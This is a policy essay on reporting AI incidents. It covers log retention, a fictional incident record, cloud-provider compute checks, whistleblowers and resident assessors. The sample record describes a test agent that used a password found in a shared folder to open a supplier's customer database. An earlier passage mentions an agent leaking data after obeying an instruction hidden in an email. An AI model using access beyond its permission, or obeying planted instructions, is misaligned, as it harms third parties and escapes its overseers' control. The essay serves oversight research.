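The cause of an incident is the hardest part to record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into faults in the system, conditions around it, and errors by the agent. For example, an agent might leak private data because its developer did not filter incoming text, an attacker hid an instruction in an email, and the agent treated that instruction as a genuine request. To separate these causes, investigators need the agent's complete logs, including its written reasoning, although that reasoning does not always reflect how the model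 reached its answer.

Complete logs are too large and too private to send with every report, so Ezell and colleagues want the report to give the exact model version and the tools the agent had, while the developer keeps the full logs for investigators. But developers may not keep the logs long enough. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. If a customer's agent had caused a breach like that, the logs might have been gone by then.

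### A sample record

The following record is fictional. It uses fields from Sidhu and colleagues and from Ezell and colleagues, and adds a count of similar events and an access level for each field. "Researchers" means approved researchers and officials.

| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Incident 2028-017, final report, first filed 10 March 2028 | Public |
| Developer | Northfield AI | Researchers |
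| Model | NF-4.2, unreleased, from training run 2027-006 | Researchers |
| Training compute | 4 × 10^25 operations (known) | Officials; researchers see a range |
| Setting | Internal test of software repair, with internet access | Public |
| Start | 9 March, 14:02 (known) | Researchers |
| Detection | 14:13, by an automatic monitor (known) | Researchers |
| End | 14:20, when staff stopped the agent (known) | Researchers |
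| What happened | The agent found a supplier's password in a shared folder and opened the supplier's customer database | Public |
| Harm | None found; the agent could have read about 200 customer records (estimated) | Public |
| Suspected causes | A working password in the test files (known); an instruction to use any available access (estimated) | Researchers |
| Similar events | 3 in 18,400 test sessions that quarter (known) | Researchers |
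| Second report | The supplier's, filed 12 March; the times agree to within two minutes | Researchers |
| Correction | Staff removed working passwords from all test files on 11 March | Public |
| Full logs | The developer keeps them until March 2033 | Officials, on request |
| Exact method of entry | Separate encrypted file | Named officials only |

California would not require a report of this event because nobody was hurt, the agent did not deceive its developer, and the model is below the compute threshold. But other developers could act on the correction the same day by searching their own test files for passwords, so the authority should circulate that line immediately rather than hold it for an annual report.

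Similar events occurred in about one in 6,100 sessions. If the next quarter brought one event in 20,000 sessions, the improvement could still be luck, but a trend sustained over two or three years would be evidence of a real change.

### Who could file a second report

Cloud companies are the best check on training compute. Suppose a provider reports that a developer rented 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, so if they averaged 30–50% of it, the total would be between 3.1 × 10^25 and 5.2 × 10^25. Northfield's figure of 4 × 10^25 falls within that range, but a developer that claimed 1 × 10^25 would have to explain the difference. This check can expose only large understatements, and it fails when the developer owns the data centre,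 as Google generally does.

Outside evaluators could send their results straight to the authority. They often work under contracts that let the developer decide what they publish, so the law would have to override any clause that stopped them from reporting to the government.

Victims and users notice things that automatic monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38% of the incidents. Hugging Face likewise caught OpenAI's agents before OpenAI had connected the activity to them. Users seldom know which model version they used, so their reporting form should be short, and officials should get the technical details from the developer.

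Whistleblowers are the only likely source of information that a company conceals. Wei and Heim note that SB 53 set up a hotline for public reports. Croxton and colleagues would forbid employers from punishing staff who go to the government. An employee's account may be partial or mistaken, but it can tell officials which logs to request before the company deletes them.

### Assessors inside the companies

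Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outside evaluators access that goes beyond written reports. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's in October 2026. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

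A resident assessor can investigate details missing from a report. If a company reports that a monitor caught an agent after 11 minutes, the assessor can find out how often the monitor misses such cases and whether staff ignored an earlier alert. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came from this kind of evidence, which the company had left out of its public report.

Unlike bank examiners, who work for the government and have legal powers, METR depends on Anthropic's consent for access. Assessors also write about whatever seems important at the time, so their reports may not be comparable across companies or years. An archive, by contrast, records answers to the same questions every year but offers little chance to probe them.

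Developer reports and resident assessors would work well together. The authority could pick a random tenth of each developer's reports and have a resident assessor check them against the internal logs. If the assessor found errors in 3 of 20 reports, analysts would know roughly how far to trust the others. For the findings to count as independent evidence, the assessor would need a legal right to see the logs and to send the findings to the authority without the developer's approval.

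### Secrets, security and staff

The safest way to protect a dangerous detail is to leave it out of the central archive. A developer could keep the full log files and send the authority only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the files. Officials could inspect the originals when needed and check them against the code, which would no longer match if anyone had changed them. A developer could still lose or delete the files, so the law would need to set a retention period and a penalty.

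This approach suits model weights, instructions for an attack and most private user data. It would not work for basic facts such as computing power and test results, because analysts have to compare those across companies. The authority would have to store these facts itself, on computers with no direct connection to the internet, and record every search.

Running the archive would not take a large agency. Suppose ten developers each file 60 reports a year on training runs, evaluations and incidents. If each report takes two days to check, and ten serious cases take 100 days each to investigate, the total is 2,200 working days, or about ten full-time analysts. The agency would also need security staff, programmers and people to supervise outside researchers. In 2024, Croxton and colleagues roughly estimated, from the budgets of other federal programmes, that a voluntary national system would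 cost $10–25 million a year. That range seems plausible for a compulsory system limited to frontier developers.

Incident reports would cost companies little because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, companies pay for them only when something goes wrong. Training and evaluation reports would be a regular expense, but a small one compared with the cost of the training run.

Hiring analysts is likely to be harder than funding them. They would need to understand how developers train and test models, and those developers could pay them far more. Secondments from universities and resident assessors would help, provided nobody checked reports from a company they had recently worked for or hoped to join. An agency that could recruit only three analysts should ask for shorter reports and spend most of its time on near misses and the evaluations that come closest to a dangerous result.
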